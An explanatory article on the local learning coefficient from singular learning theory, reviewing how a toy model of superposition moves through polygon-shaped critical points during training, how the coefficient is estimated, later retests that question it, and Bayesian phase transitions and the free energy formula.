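# The local learning coefficient and stages of training in a toy model of superposition

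## The toy model and the measure of complexity

The toy model of superposition is a small neural network that must store more features than it has dimensions. In its two-dimensional version, each stored feature can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) found in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* that this network trains in stages. The arrows settle for a while into one polygon-shaped configuration, then quickly rearrange into another. At every rearrangement they observed, the network's error dropped while an estimate of its complexity rose.

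The complexity measure is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models, such as neural networks, in which different weights can give the same function. The paper came out in October 2023, and four of its five authors worked at the University of Melbourne. Liam Carroll, whom the authors thank for feedback, presented the result to AI alignment researchers in a post, *Growth and Form in a Toy Model of Superposition*. One hope he describes is that a measure like this could reveal a change in a network's internal structure even when nobody knows which structures to look for. A toy model is a sensible place to test that hope because researchers can work out its structures exactly.

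### The network

Individual neurons in trained networks often respond to several unrelated things, which makes the networks hard to interpret. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built the toy model in *Toy Models of Superposition* to study one explanation. Many features of the world are rare. Most words in a text, for instance, do not refer to Martin Luther King. A network could therefore pack many rare features into the same few dimensions and only occasionally confuse them. They call the packing superposition and the confusion interference.

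The network multiplies a list of feature values x by a matrix W, which has fewer rows than columns, to get a shorter list Wx. To recover the original list, it multiplies Wx by the transpose of W, adds a bias to each output, and replaces negative outputs with zero (the ReLU operation). The output is therefore ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where b is the list of biases. Column i of W is the vector that represents feature i in the smaller space. Training adjusts only W and b. Elhage and colleagues set each feature to zero with a fixed probability and otherwise drew it uniformly between 0 and 1. The loss was the squared difference between input and output, with more weight on more important features.

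The network stores more features when the features are rarer. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with five features and two dimensions. When the features were common, the network gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

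The ReLU makes this possible. Suppose only feature i is active, with size x. Output j then receives x times the dot product of columns i and j, plus its own bias. If the columns are more than a right angle apart, the dot product is negative, the ReLU removes it, and the overlap does not increase the loss. If they are less than a right angle apart, some of feature i leaks into output j, though a negative bias can cancel a small leak. A network without the ReLU cannot remove the overlap this way, and storing more features than it has dimensions never lowers its loss.

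Elhage and colleagues also noticed "energy level"-like jumps during training, in which the loss stays level for a while and then falls suddenly. Chen and colleagues studied these jumps. To make the mathematics tractable, they considered the limit in which features are so rare that exactly one is active at a time. Their main case has six inputs and two hidden dimensions, so W has 12 entries, b has six, and the network has 18 parameters. Each data point has one active feature, chosen at random from the six, with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The other features are zero. The loss is squared error, with all features weighted equally.

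Chen and colleagues derived an exact formula for the population loss, the average error over the true data distribution rather than a finite sample. For scale, a network that always outputs zero has a population loss of 1/3, the average square of a uniform random number between 0 and 1.

### Polygons as critical points

A critical point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient of the loss is zero. Gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to that gradient, so it slows down near critical points, which makes them a likely cause of the plateaus. The critical points of interest in this network are regular polygons, or k-gons, where k is the number of corners. Each k-gon is a family of points, because rotating all the arrows together leaves the network's output unchanged, and relabelling the features leaves the loss unchanged.

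In the 4-gon, four columns are arrows of length 1 pointing north, east, south and west, with zero biases. The other two columns have zero length and negative biases. Opposite arrows have a negative dot product, which the ReLU sets to zero, and neighbouring arrows have a dot product of exactly zero. So the network reproduces four features perfectly and outputs zero for the other two. Each ignored feature adds 1/18 to the loss (a 1/6 chance of being active times an average squared error of 1/3), so the total loss is 1/9, or about 0.111.

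In the 5-gon the arrows stand 72 degrees apart, so neighbours overlap. Their length grows to 1.17 and their biases fall to −0.28. These values imply that a feature leaks into its neighbours' outputs only when its size passes about 0.67, and that the leak is only 0.14 at full size. The drawback of the negative bias is that the network outputs zero for any feature smaller than about 0.21. The ignored sixth feature accounts for 0.056 of the total loss of 0.069.

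The 6-gon represents all six features, but its arrows are only 60 degrees apart. Each arrow has length 1.32 and each bias is −0.62. Features below about 0.35 are output as zero, and a feature at full size leaks 0.25 into each neighbour's output. The loss is still lower, at 0.048, and *Growth and Form in a Toy Model of Superposition* identifies the 6-gon as the global minimum. However, Elhage and colleagues had remarked in passing that models will not embed six independent features as a hexagon, so training may not reach the 6-gon even though it is the best solution in this limit.

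Superscripts record unusual biases. A plus marks an unused column whose bias is positive, and at a critical point that bias must equal 1/12. This is a feature's average value, since each feature is active one time in six and has an average size of one half when active. The network outputs this value as its best constant estimate of a feature it does not store, which lowers the loss by about 0.007 for each such feature.

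A minus marks a corner of the polygon whose bias is so far below zero that its output never fires. The feature at that corner is lost, and its arrow can have any sufficiently short length. Chen and colleagues saw this only in squares. A 4⁺⁺⁻-gon, for example, is a square with one dead corner and positive biases on both unused columns. Large negative biases on unused columns are not marked with a minus. This confused at least one reader of *Growth and Form in a Toy Model of Superposition*, who asked in the comments why a tall bar in one plot had not been counted.

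The catalogue for six features lists 18 families. Fifteen are squares (with zero, one or two pluses and zero to four minuses), and the other three are the 5-gon, the 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon. Chen and colleagues proved that these are critical points but do not claim to have found them all. The post says there are probably many more at high loss, where training seems not to go, but expresses confidence that the list includes the important ones.

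The tidy geometry may also be specific to small numbers of features. Regular polygons that use every column are critical points for five, six, seven and eight features. A computer search by the same group found no such critical points for nine to 203 features, excluding multiples of four. Elhage and colleagues had already suspected that such elegant structure was partly a quirk of the toy model.

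### The local learning coefficient

Pick a critical point where the loss is at a local minimum, and consider all the nearby weights whose loss is higher by no more than some small tolerance ε. These weights fill a region with a certain volume. As ε shrinks, so does the volume, and for small ε it behaves like

V(ε) ≈ C · ε^λ

up to logarithmic factors, where C is a constant. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. When λ is low the volume shrinks slowly, so a great many settings of the weights are nearly as good as the one in the middle, and it takes little precision to specify a setting that works. This is the sense in which a low λ means a simple solution. The usual word for this freedom to change the weights at little or no cost in loss is degeneracy.

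In the ordinary case, the loss rises with the square of the distance from the minimum in every direction, so the region's width in each direction is proportional to √ε. With d parameters, the volume is then proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. Statisticians call such a model regular. If the loss is exactly flat in one direction, the width in that direction doesn't depend on ε, and the direction adds nothing to λ. So when the loss is curved this way in some directions and exactly flat in the rest, λ is half the number of curved directions.

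Counting curved directions does not always give λ. For the functions w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴, all second derivatives are zero at the origin, so the count is zero for both, yet λ is 1/2 for the sum and 1/4 for the product. The definition by volume works in both cases, which is why it is preferable to the more familiar measures of a minimum's flatness.

The simple count does work for the 5-gon, the 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon. At the 6-gon, every arrow and bias is fixed, except that the whole figure can rotate freely. That leaves 17 curved directions out of 18, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5.

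The 5-gon has an unused column. Its bias can be any negative number, and the column can point in any direction as long as it stays short, because the negative biases on all six outputs outweigh its contributions. The column's two entries and its bias therefore give three free directions, and rotation gives a fourth. Fourteen curved directions remain, so λ = 14/2 = 7.

If the unused column has a positive bias, that bias must be exactly 1/12 and the column must have zero length, so the 5⁺-gon again has only one free direction and a local learning coefficient of 8.5. Chen and colleagues confirmed this value by computing the matrix of second derivatives, which has a single zero eigenvalue, due to rotation.

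| Critical point | Free directions | λ | Population loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 4 | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5⁺-gon | 1 | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | 1 | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Halving the tolerance shrinks the region around the 5-gon by a factor of 128 and the region around the 6-gon by a factor of about 362, so a gap of 1.5 in λ is considerable.

In the table, the 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon have the same λ, even though the 5⁺-gon stores five features and the 6-gon stores six. The LLC measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights, which is related to how much the network represents but not identical to it. The 5⁺-gon uses three parameters' worth of precision to make a constant guess for its sixth feature, while the 6-gon uses the same amount to represent that feature.

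Squares have no single set of curved directions to count, because the loss is not twice continuously differentiable there. In a 4-gon the neighbouring arrows are exactly perpendicular and the biases are exactly zero, which puts several outputs right on the kink of the ReLU. Tilting two neighbours slightly together makes one leak into the other, but tilting them slightly apart has no effect. The slope of the loss is therefore zero at the square, but its curvature depends on the direction of approach. For the smaller network with four features, Chen and colleagues obtained candidate values of 4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5 for the standard square, depending on the region from which one approaches. For six features they have no theoretical values for the squares. The post mentions a "reasonably good idea" of some of them, unpublished because of this same complication.

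This gap matters for the main finding because most of the plateaus in the training runs are squares, for which only an estimate of λ is available.

### Estimating the coefficient

Edmund Lau, Susan Wei and Daniel Murfet, who also co-wrote the toy-model paper, introduced the estimator earlier in 2023 in *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*. Measuring a volume directly is infeasible in many dimensions, so their method randomly perturbs the weights around the point of interest and records how much the loss rises.

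It starts from the weights in question, w*, and a dataset of n examples, and takes a long series of small steps. Each step combines three movements: a push downhill along the gradient of the loss, a pull back towards w* that strengthens with distance, as a spring's would, and a random kick. The kicks make the weights explore. The gradient keeps them where the loss is low, and the spring stops them from drifting off along a flat direction into some other part of the landscape. (Samplers of this kind go by the name of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics.) Along the way one records the loss at each step, and at the end computes

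λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss over the steps − loss at w*)

The hat marks an estimate. In the bowl example, the method sets the strength of the gradient relative to the noise so that each curved direction raises the average loss by about half of (log n)/n. A flat direction adds nothing, because moving the weights along it doesn't change the loss. Multiplying the total increase by n/log n therefore gives half the number of curved directions, which matches the volume definition. Watanabe's theory shows that the two also agree at points where there is no simple count of curved directions.

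In practice the estimate depends on the step size, the number of steps and the stiffness of the spring, although the true λ depends on none of these. The three exact values in the table can be used to check the estimates. Chen and colleagues used 5,000 data points and ten separate series of 10,000 steps for each critical point, and chose the step sizes by hand. They discarded any series that spent more than 5% of its steps at a loss below that of the critical point, a sign that the weights had moved away to a better solution.

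With that much care, the estimates were 7.7 for the 5-gon, 9.0 for the 6-gon and 9.9 for the 5⁺-gon, with standard deviations across the series of 0.85, 0.59 and 1.27. All three are too high, and the estimates for the 6-gon and 5⁺-gon, which should both be 8.5, differ by almost one. A square with four dead corners and no positive biases outputs zero for every input, as does every nearby setting of the weights, so its λ should be zero. The estimate was 0.000. For the standard 4-gon it was 5.3. The estimates seem accurate enough to distinguish a square from a pentagon, but not to settle a difference of one unit.

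The group could not tune the settings for each critical point during training, because they did not know in advance which ones a run would visit. They instead used a fixed setting of 500 steps throughout, which gave negative estimates at the most degenerate squares, even though the true λ cannot be negative.

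## Training runs on the toy model: the 2023 result and the 2026 retests

Chen and colleagues trained the six-feature network in two experiments. In one, they began each run at a square and added Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.01) to the weights, using 30 random seeds. They chose this start because it takes a run to high-loss critical points within a few steps, with lower-loss ones still to reach, so transitions are easier to observe. The training set had 1,000 examples. Each step used 20 of them at a learning rate of 0.005, and each run went through the whole set 4,500 times, or 225,000 steps.

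Every 30 passes through the data, they estimated the LLC at the current weights. They also recorded the training loss, the loss on a test set of 5,000 examples, and the loss given by the exact formula.

### A run from the square to the pentagon

The run that Chen and colleagues feature goes from 4⁺⁺⁻ to 4⁺ to 5. On the first plateau, one corner of the square is dead and both spare columns are unused, so the network reproduces only three features, and its loss is 0.153.

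Then one of the spare columns grows into a fourth corner. The model now reconstructs four features correctly, and the loss falls to 0.104. The last spare column, which has a positive bias, grows next, and the other four rotate away from it. All five columns settle into the pentagon, slightly longer than before and with negative biases, and the loss falls to 0.069.

The estimated LLC, λ̂, jumps at both drops in the loss. Chen and colleagues call the two curves "opposing staircases" because λ̂ goes up as the loss goes down. Separate, more careful estimates for the three polygons gave 4.1, 5.8 and 7.7. The test loss falls along with the training loss, so the network is finding better solutions rather than memorising its examples. The published λ̂ curve is a moving average over six estimates, or about 180 passes through the data, which is too coarse to show whether the loss or the LLC changed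 first.

### The other transitions

Of the runs from the 30 seeds, the paper shows every one that had a transition. There are at most eight such runs, the featured run and seven more, so most seeds had no transition. The table lists the transitions in these eight runs. Its losses follow from the catalogue of critical points, and its values of λ̂ are the careful estimates.

| Transition | Loss | Estimated LLC | Runs |
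|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻ | 0.271 → 0.222 | 1.6 → 1.7 | 1 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ | 0.264 → 0.215 | 1.9 → 2.1 | 1 |
| 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻ | 0.215 → 0.167 | 2.1 → 3.0 | 1 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ | 0.208 → 0.160 | 2.6 → 3.4 | 1 |
| 4⁺⁻ → 4 | 0.160 → 0.111 | 3.4 → 5.3 | 2 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ | 0.153 → 0.104 | 4.1 → 5.8 | 1 |
| 4⁺ → 5 | 0.104 → 0.069 | 5.8 → 7.7 | 4 |

λ̂ rises in every row, but the first two rises are tiny. They amount to 0.07 and 0.2, while the standard deviations of the estimates involved are between 0.8 and 1.0. For these two transitions, the careful estimates can't establish that complexity went up at all. The evidence is much better lower down the table, where the steps are larger.

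The superscripts also follow a pattern, in which each transition uses up one positive bias and a run makes no more transitions once none is left. The ReLU probably explains this. A spare column with a positive bias still produces an output, so the loss has a gradient with respect to that output and training can turn the column into a corner. An output stuck at zero passes back no gradient, so a dead feature tends to stay dead. If this is right, the first plateau largely determines where a run ends. A run that begins at 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ can make two transitions and then has to stop at 4⁻, with a loss more than twice that of the pentagon. By the same count, reaching the 6-gon would require a square with two positive biases and no dead corners, and none of the eight runs passes through one.

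The paper's list of observed transitions also includes 5 → 5⁺, in which a positive bias appears instead of vanishing, but none of the eight runs has that label. This transition would be odd under the explanation above, unless the spare bias was still close to zero when the run reached the pentagon.

### Runs from scattered starting points

Starting next to a square makes it less surprising that the runs visit squares. The other experiment partly addresses this concern. Chen and colleagues started 400 runs from random samples of the Bayesian posterior for a dataset of only 100 examples. The posterior is the probability distribution over weights obtained by combining a prior with the data, and it is still spread widely with so few examples. Each run then trained on 1,000 examples for 5,000 passes.

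The plateaus again occurred at the losses of the catalogued critical points, and λ̂ was higher on plateaus with lower loss. This is stronger evidence than the first experiment gave that the polygons govern training, because these runs were not deliberately started near a square. Still, neither experiment started from small random weights, as neural network training ordinarily does.

When the 18 catalogued points are sorted from highest loss to lowest, the careful estimates of λ̂ rise almost without exception. Only two of the 153 possible pairs are out of order: 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ with 4⁻⁻, and 5⁺ with 6. So when a run moves from one catalogued point to another with lower loss, λ̂ is nearly guaranteed to rise. The empirical finding is that training pauses at these points. Given those pauses, the opposing staircases follow from the shape of the loss landscape, so they are not separate evidence that gradient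 descent favors simple solutions early on.

That doesn't make the pattern trivial, since a landscape could have had simple solutions with low loss. Training can also skip entries in the catalogue. For instance, the step from 4⁺⁺⁻ to 4⁺ skips the standard 4-gon, whose loss of 0.111 is between theirs.

### How far to trust the estimates

Even the careful estimates are 6% to 17% too high for the three polygons with exact values, or about one standard deviation each. The spurious gap between the 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon accounts for one of the two pairs that are out of order.

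The negative estimates along the training curves have another cause. At a high-loss square, the sampler can move to a different critical point with a lower loss, which brings the average loss during sampling below the loss at the starting weights. Chen and colleagues show this happening in a sampling run where the recorded loss drops to a new level partway through and stays there.

The remedy is to take more, smaller steps and discard the sampling runs that escape. The careful estimates used step sizes from 0.00005 for the pentagons and the hexagon down to 0.0000005 for squares with four dead corners. The estimates along the training curves used a step size of 0.001 throughout, which is 20 to 2,000 times larger, and kept every sampling run.

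This error matters because it biases the estimates towards showing a staircase. The higher the loss at a critical point, the more room the sampler has to slide downhill and the more likely the estimate is to be too low, so part of the rise in the training curves could come from the estimator. The careful estimates largely remove this worry for the transitions between the better squares and the pentagon, since the rise remains when the sampler stays near the critical point. The authors also report that the ordering of the estimates agrees with theory even where the values are wrong, but the height of a step early in a training curve means very little.

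### The 2026 retests

A researcher who reran the toy model in 2026 with 20 random seeds, and posted the results on a forum, was much less impressed with the LLC. The researcher studied a jump in the effective rank of the weight matrix, a measure of how evenly the arrows use the two available dimensions. It is 2 when they use both equally and lower when they favour one direction. In about a quarter of the runs, the effective rank levelled off at around 1.81 and then jumped to 2.00, and λ̂ was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen moments of the same run. The other runs had no such clean jump, and about one in five got stuck at a poor solution.

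The two experiments counted different things, although a quarter is close to the share of seeds with a transition in 2023 (at most eight of 30). The most common transition in the table is between the 4⁺-gon and the 5-gon. Both spread their arrows evenly over the plane, so the effective rank is 2 before and after, and someone watching only the effective rank would miss the transition.

The same researcher then varied the sparsity, the share of the time that each feature is absent. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network keeps two features and drops the rest, so no superposition forms. Yet λ̂ drifted about three times as much there as at 0.7, the setting of the main experiment, when it should have been fairly steady if its changes were a sign of superposition. The timing didn't match either, because features emerged around step 700, while λ̂ rose much later, with the rank jump.

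The sparsity test is good evidence against inferring from movements of λ̂ alone that a particular kind of structure has formed, but it is weaker evidence against the 2023 result. When a network learns to store two features and ignore the others, the loss also constrains its weights more or less tightly than before. λ̂ should respond to that change, even though the LLC has no special connection with superposition.

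The other retest seems to contradict the 2023 result outright. In *Dead-Direction Signatures*, Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026) looked for substitutes for the LLC that take less compute, based on the spectra of a network's activations and gradients, and used the toy model as one benchmark. They trained a network with six features and two hidden dimensions for 20,000 steps and located its main transition at around step 250. Between step 0 and step 250, the loss fell from 0.0013 to 0.00082. The estimated LLC also fell, from 0.243 to 0.075 (a factor of about 3.3), whereas it should have risen under the opposing staircases pattern.

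The two set-ups have little in common beyond the size of the network.

| | Chen and colleagues | Shirodkar and Narayanan |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Noisy square, or a posterior sample | Untrained network |
| Optimiser | Minibatch gradient descent | Adam |
| Sparsity | Exactly one active feature per example | Each feature absent 99.9% of the time |
| Feature importance | Equal | Falls by a factor of 0.85 per feature |
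| Runs | 30 and 400 | 1 |
| Comparison | One plateau with another | Step 0 with step 250 |

The optimiser is the least likely cause of the difference. Adam rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradient, which can change which critical points a run visits and how long it stays there. But the LLC is a property of a point in the loss landscape and doesn't depend on how the run got there. Unequal importance does change the landscape. Swapping two features now alters the loss, so the polygons need not stay regular, and some values of λ may shift. Still, there is no obvious reason why unequal importance would turn a rise into a threefold fall.

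Sparsity is a more serious candidate, partly because at 99.9% sparsity about 99.4% of examples contain no active feature. On these examples, only positive biases can cause error. When the biases are near zero, nudging them upwards therefore raises the loss on almost every example, but when they are clearly negative, small changes to them have no effect on the loss from these examples. If training pushed the biases down during the first 250 steps, λ̂ could fall for that reason alone. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check by recording the biases. Nothing similar could have happened in 2023, when every example had exactly one active feature.

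The other reason has to do with the estimator. A spring holds the sampler near its starting weights, and the loss has to be strong enough to matter next to the spring. In the simple bowl, where the exact answer is half the number of curved directions, each direction actually contributes

½ × g / (g + s)

where g is the strength of the pull from the loss in that direction and s is the stiffness of the spring. If g is much larger than s, this is close to one half, as it should be. If g is much smaller, the contribution is close to zero and proportional to g, so the estimate reflects how steep the bowl is and no longer counts its directions. In the 2023 experiments each feature was active in one example out of six. At 99.9% sparsity it is active in one out of a thousand, which makes the pull from the active features about 170 times weaker unless the settings compensate.

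Shirodkar and Narayanan give detailed sampler settings for their other benchmarks, but their calibration table does not include the toy model. On one set of deep linear networks (networks without a nonlinear activation such as ReLU), they found that two ways of choosing the settings gave estimates that differed by a factor of roughly 100. Values of 0.243 and 0.075 are also far below the exact value of 7 for a pentagon, and may reflect the strength of the loss relative to the spring more than degeneracy.

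The starting point could also resolve the conflict on its own. The 2023 claim is that λ̂ rises when training moves from one critical point to another with lower loss. An untrained network with random weights is not at a critical point. The definition of the LLC by volume assumes a local minimum, so the figure for step 0 has no clear meaning as a learning coefficient.

It is doubtful whether step 250 was a plateau either. If the importance weights are 1, 0.85, 0.85² and so on, a network that stores the four most important features as a square has about three-quarters less error than one that always outputs zero. By step 250 the loss had fallen by little more than a third. The network may well have still been forming its first polygon, in which case the staircase had not begun.

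A sparsity sweep in the same paper used five seeds per setting, again with six features and two dimensions, but it compared only the spectral measures and reported no LLC. The evidence for the fall in λ̂ therefore comes from one run, and from a comparison that the 2023 claim does not cover. It is still a reason for caution about using λ̂ as a detector. Researchers can use the toy model's list of critical points to decide which moments of training they can fairly compare, but they have no such list for larger networks. There, a curve of λ̂ that starts at step 0 will include stretches in which the number is hard to interpret.

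## Bayesian phase transitions and what they say about training

The polygons also matter for Bayesian learning, which has no training steps and uses data to update a prior distribution over weights into a posterior. With little data, most of the posterior probability may lie around one polygon, and with more data it may lie around another. Chen and colleagues call the region around each polygon a phase, and a shift from one phase to another a Bayesian phase transition. Singular learning theory has a formula for when these transitions should happen. The toy model is a good place to check it because the exact loss and λ are available for some of the polygons.

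### The free energy formula

The posterior weight of a setting w is its prior density times e^(−nLₙ(w)), where n is the number of data points and Lₙ(w) is the average loss on them. The weight of a phase is the total over all the settings in it, and its free energy F is minus the logarithm of that total. The phase with the lowest free energy therefore holds the most posterior probability. A difference of 1 in free energy means a factor of e, or about 2.7, in probability. For large n, Watanabe's formula says that

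F ≈ nL + λ log n + c

where L and λ are the loss and the local learning coefficient at the critical point in the middle of the phase.

The term nL is the penalty for error. It grows in proportion to the amount of data because each new data point multiplies the weight of a setting by e^(−loss).

The term λ log n penalizes complexity, and it comes from the volume that defines λ. A setting whose loss exceeds L by much more than 1/n contributes almost nothing to the total, because the exponential makes its weight tiny. The total therefore depends mainly on the volume of settings whose loss is within about 1/n of L. This volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ, so its negative logarithm is λ log n plus a constant.

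The constant c collects the remaining terms, including the prior density at the critical point and some terms that grow so slowly with n that Chen and colleagues treat them as fixed.

When n goes from 100 to 1,000, the cost of error grows tenfold but the cost of complexity grows by only half. With few data points, a simple phase can therefore have the lowest free energy despite its high loss. With enough data points, the phase with the lower loss always overtakes it, however complex it is. The crossover comes at the n that solves

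n ΔL + Δλ log n + Δc = 0

where each Δ is the value for the new phase minus the value for the old one.

### From the pentagon to the hexagon

Going from the 5-gon to the 6-gon lowers the loss by 0.02055 and raises λ by 1.5. For the constant, Chen and colleagues use only the contribution of the prior, a standard normal distribution for every weight and bias. Its density falls with the squared length of the weights, and the 6-gon has more arrows, longer arrows and more negative biases. Half the squared length is 3.62417 for the 5-gon and 6.37767 for the 6-gon, a difference of 2.7535, so the prior density is about 16 times lower at the 6-gon. The equation becomes

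−0.02055n + 1.5 log n + 2.7535 = 0

and its solution is n ≈ 601. Without the constant it would be about 445.

Putting the published values into the formula gives these free energies:

| Data points | 5-gon | 5⁺-gon | 6-gon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 73.1 | 79.3 | 76.6 |
| 600 | 89.6 | 95.1 | 89.7 |
| 1,000 | 120.7 | 124.1 | 113.3 |
| 2,000 | 194.3 | 191.8 | 167.4 |

To test whether the crossover happens, Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior with the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a standard sampling method. For each sample size they generated ten datasets. On each dataset they ran six chains from random starting points and kept 3,000 samples in total. They sorted the samples into phases by counting the corners of the figure that encloses the arrows and the number of positive biases. Because this sorting makes mistakes, they also grouped similar samples and inspected members of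 each group by eye.

The 6-gon overtook the 5-gon between 600 and 700 data points, close to the predicted 601. Below about 400, the comparison is unreliable because the posterior is so spread out that many samples resemble no known polygon. With five features instead of six, sampling also showed the predicted transition from the 4-gon to the 5-gon. The 4⁺-gon never dominated there, as the theory predicts, although its loss is lower than the 4-gon's.

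The formula works well here given that it strictly holds only as n goes to infinity, but it is less precise than the match between 601 and 600–700 suggests. The constant should also reflect how sharply the loss curves around each polygon and how much room the flat directions offer, and the calculation includes neither. Each error of 1 in the constant moves the crossover by about 55 data points. The formula also seems to exaggerate how much more probable one phase is than the other. At 1,000 data points, it makes the 6-gon about 50,000 times as probable as the 5⁺-gon, yet a sampling run at that size produced a few 5⁺-gons.

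The likelihood that Chen and colleagues say they sampled from has a ½ in front of the squared error, but the loss in their free energy calculation does not. With the ½, each data point counts for half as much and the predicted crossover moves to about 1,300, far outside the observed range. Perhaps the sampler left out the ½ and only the printed likelihood is wrong. Otherwise the agreement between the predicted and observed crossovers is partly luck, because an error of nearly 6 in the constant would have to make up the difference.

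### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

In the formula, n is the number of data points. A training run changes the parameters over time while the dataset stays fixed, so the formula doesn't directly apply to it. Chen and colleagues say that Bayesian transitions and transitions during training have no necessary relation. As n grows, the posterior may shift from one phase to another even if the two are so far apart, or separated by such a high loss barrier, that training never goes from one to the other.

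They conjecture a connection in the opposite direction, that whenever training moves from one phase to another, a Bayesian phase transition also occurs between the same two phases at some sample size. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis.

If we ignore the constants, one prediction is that λ should rise whenever the loss falls. If both fell, the new phase would have the lower free energy at every sample size, so there would be no phase transition.

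The other one is about runs with several transitions, and it assumes that these happen in the same order as the Bayesian ones. The crossover then satisfies n / log n = −Δλ/ΔL, so a later crossover means a larger increase in λ per unit decrease in loss. On a plot of loss against λ, the line for each successive transition should be less steep.

Chen and colleagues conclude that all the training transitions they saw probably have Bayesian antecedents, except for two they could not decide about, 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ and 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻. In both cases the estimated λ barely changes. They estimate that the crossovers occur at roughly 23 and 14 data points, where a large-sample formula is not very reliable for a network with 18 parameters.

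The evidence for flattening slopes is also mixed. In the featured run, the estimates of λ give slopes of about −0.029 for 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ and −0.019 for 4⁺ → 5, so the slope flattens as predicted. But if the pentagon's estimate is replaced with the exact value of 7 and the estimates for the squares are kept, the slope for 4⁺ → 5 becomes about −0.030 and the flattening disappears. Chen and colleagues call the pattern least obvious for this pair. The two runs that go through three squares do show the flattening, but they involve the least reliable estimates.

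### A transition in the wrong direction

Chen and colleagues list 5 → 5⁺ among the training transitions, but not 5 → 6. With the training set's 1,000 examples, the free energy is 120.7 for the 5-gon, 124.1 for the 5⁺-gon and 113.3 for the 6-gon. Training therefore moved from the 5-gon to a phase about one thirtieth as probable under the posterior, although the 6-gon was far more probable than either.

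This is consistent with the hypothesis, which requires only that the two phases swap order in free energy at some sample size. According to the formula, the 5-gon and the 5⁺-gon swap at about 1,600 data points, and it doesn't matter that the run had only 1,000. It also doesn't matter that the 5⁺-gon never has the lowest free energy of any phase. The 5-gon's is lower below 1,600 data points and the 6-gon's is lower above about 200, but the definition of a transition compares only two phases at a time.

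A stronger hypothesis is that training lowers the free energy at the sample size used. The transitions in the featured run satisfy this, since their crossovers come at about 195 and 380 data points, well below the 1,000 used, but the move from 5 to 5⁺ does not.

The weaker version of the hypothesis is unlikely to fail in this model, because among the catalogued polygons, those with lower loss almost always have higher estimated λ. Even if training jumped between polygons at random, with the only constraint that each jump lowered the loss, nearly every jump would still have a Bayesian antecedent. The hypothesis could fail more easily in a network where loss and complexity are less closely related.

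The 5 → 6 transition is probably missing because the output of the 5-gon's spare column is stuck at zero, which leaves training no gradient to follow towards the 6-gon. Even the posterior sampler had trouble with moves of this kind. At 4,000 data points, most chains began in the 5⁺-gon and rarely left it, and only one of them found the 6-gon.

Claims like these are hard to judge partly because people use "phase transition" for several things. A commenter on *Announcing Timaeus*, a post introducing an AI safety organisation that works on singular learning theory, complained that the term often just means an S-shaped loss curve. Such a curve can also appear when a network has to learn several components that are only useful together, and the commenter doubted that it usually reflects any change in the minima of an energy.

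Murfet, who co-wrote the toy-model paper, replied by distinguishing Bayesian transitions from dynamical ones, in which training is influenced first by one critical point and then by another. He conceded that nobody had established Bayesian transitions in networks beyond toy models, though he was reasonably confident that they exist. He also said that, for large enough n, the only real obstruction to a Bayesian antecedent is λ failing to rise. The hypothesis is therefore easy to check in larger networks, but a positive result would establish little.

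### Does free energy predict the timing?

A more demanding test is whether free energy is related to how long a transition takes. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) hypothesized that the logarithm of the transition time varies linearly with the change in free energy. The hypothesis is based on the Arrhenius law in chemistry, in which the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on an energy.

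Lakkapragada trained 60 toy models of superposition for 4,500 steps each and estimated the LLC at 100 checkpoints. A transition was any stretch of the smoothed loss curve that accounted for at least 10% of the total fall in loss. The fitted line sloped upwards with this method, but downwards with a cruder one that left out the smoothing. Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive. The transition times also fell into three clusters, perhaps because of the detection method.

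The same paper reports somewhat better results for networks that learn addition modulo 53. Such networks can grok: they first memorise the training examples and only much later begin to answer unseen ones correctly. Of 500 networks, 168 grokked, and those with a larger free-energy difference tended to have shorter transitions. However, the fit was poor, and Lakkapragada counts a downward slope as support even though the paper's formula implies an upward one if its temperature constant is positive.

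Which energy is used may matter more than the statistics. In chemistry, the speed of a reaction depends on the height of the energy barrier between the two states, while the energy difference between them determines which state is favoured. So a reaction that releases a lot of energy can still be very slow. Lakkapragada lists estimating the barriers as future work. Until someone does that, these experiments provide little evidence about whether free energy controls the timing of training.

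### Theory connecting training to the posterior

The antecedent hypothesis assumes some relation between where training goes and where the posterior is concentrated. Two theoretical papers try to derive such a relation, but both concern movement among parameter settings with similar loss, so neither covers the jumps between plateaus.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late stage of stochastic gradient descent as diffusion through a porous material. In long training runs, the weights drift more slowly than an ordinary random walk, like a particle that keeps running into dead ends. In this model, the weights settle into a distribution proportional to e^(−γL/D), where γ sets the strength of the push toward lower loss and D measures how freely the weights diffuse. D depends on the local learning coefficient.

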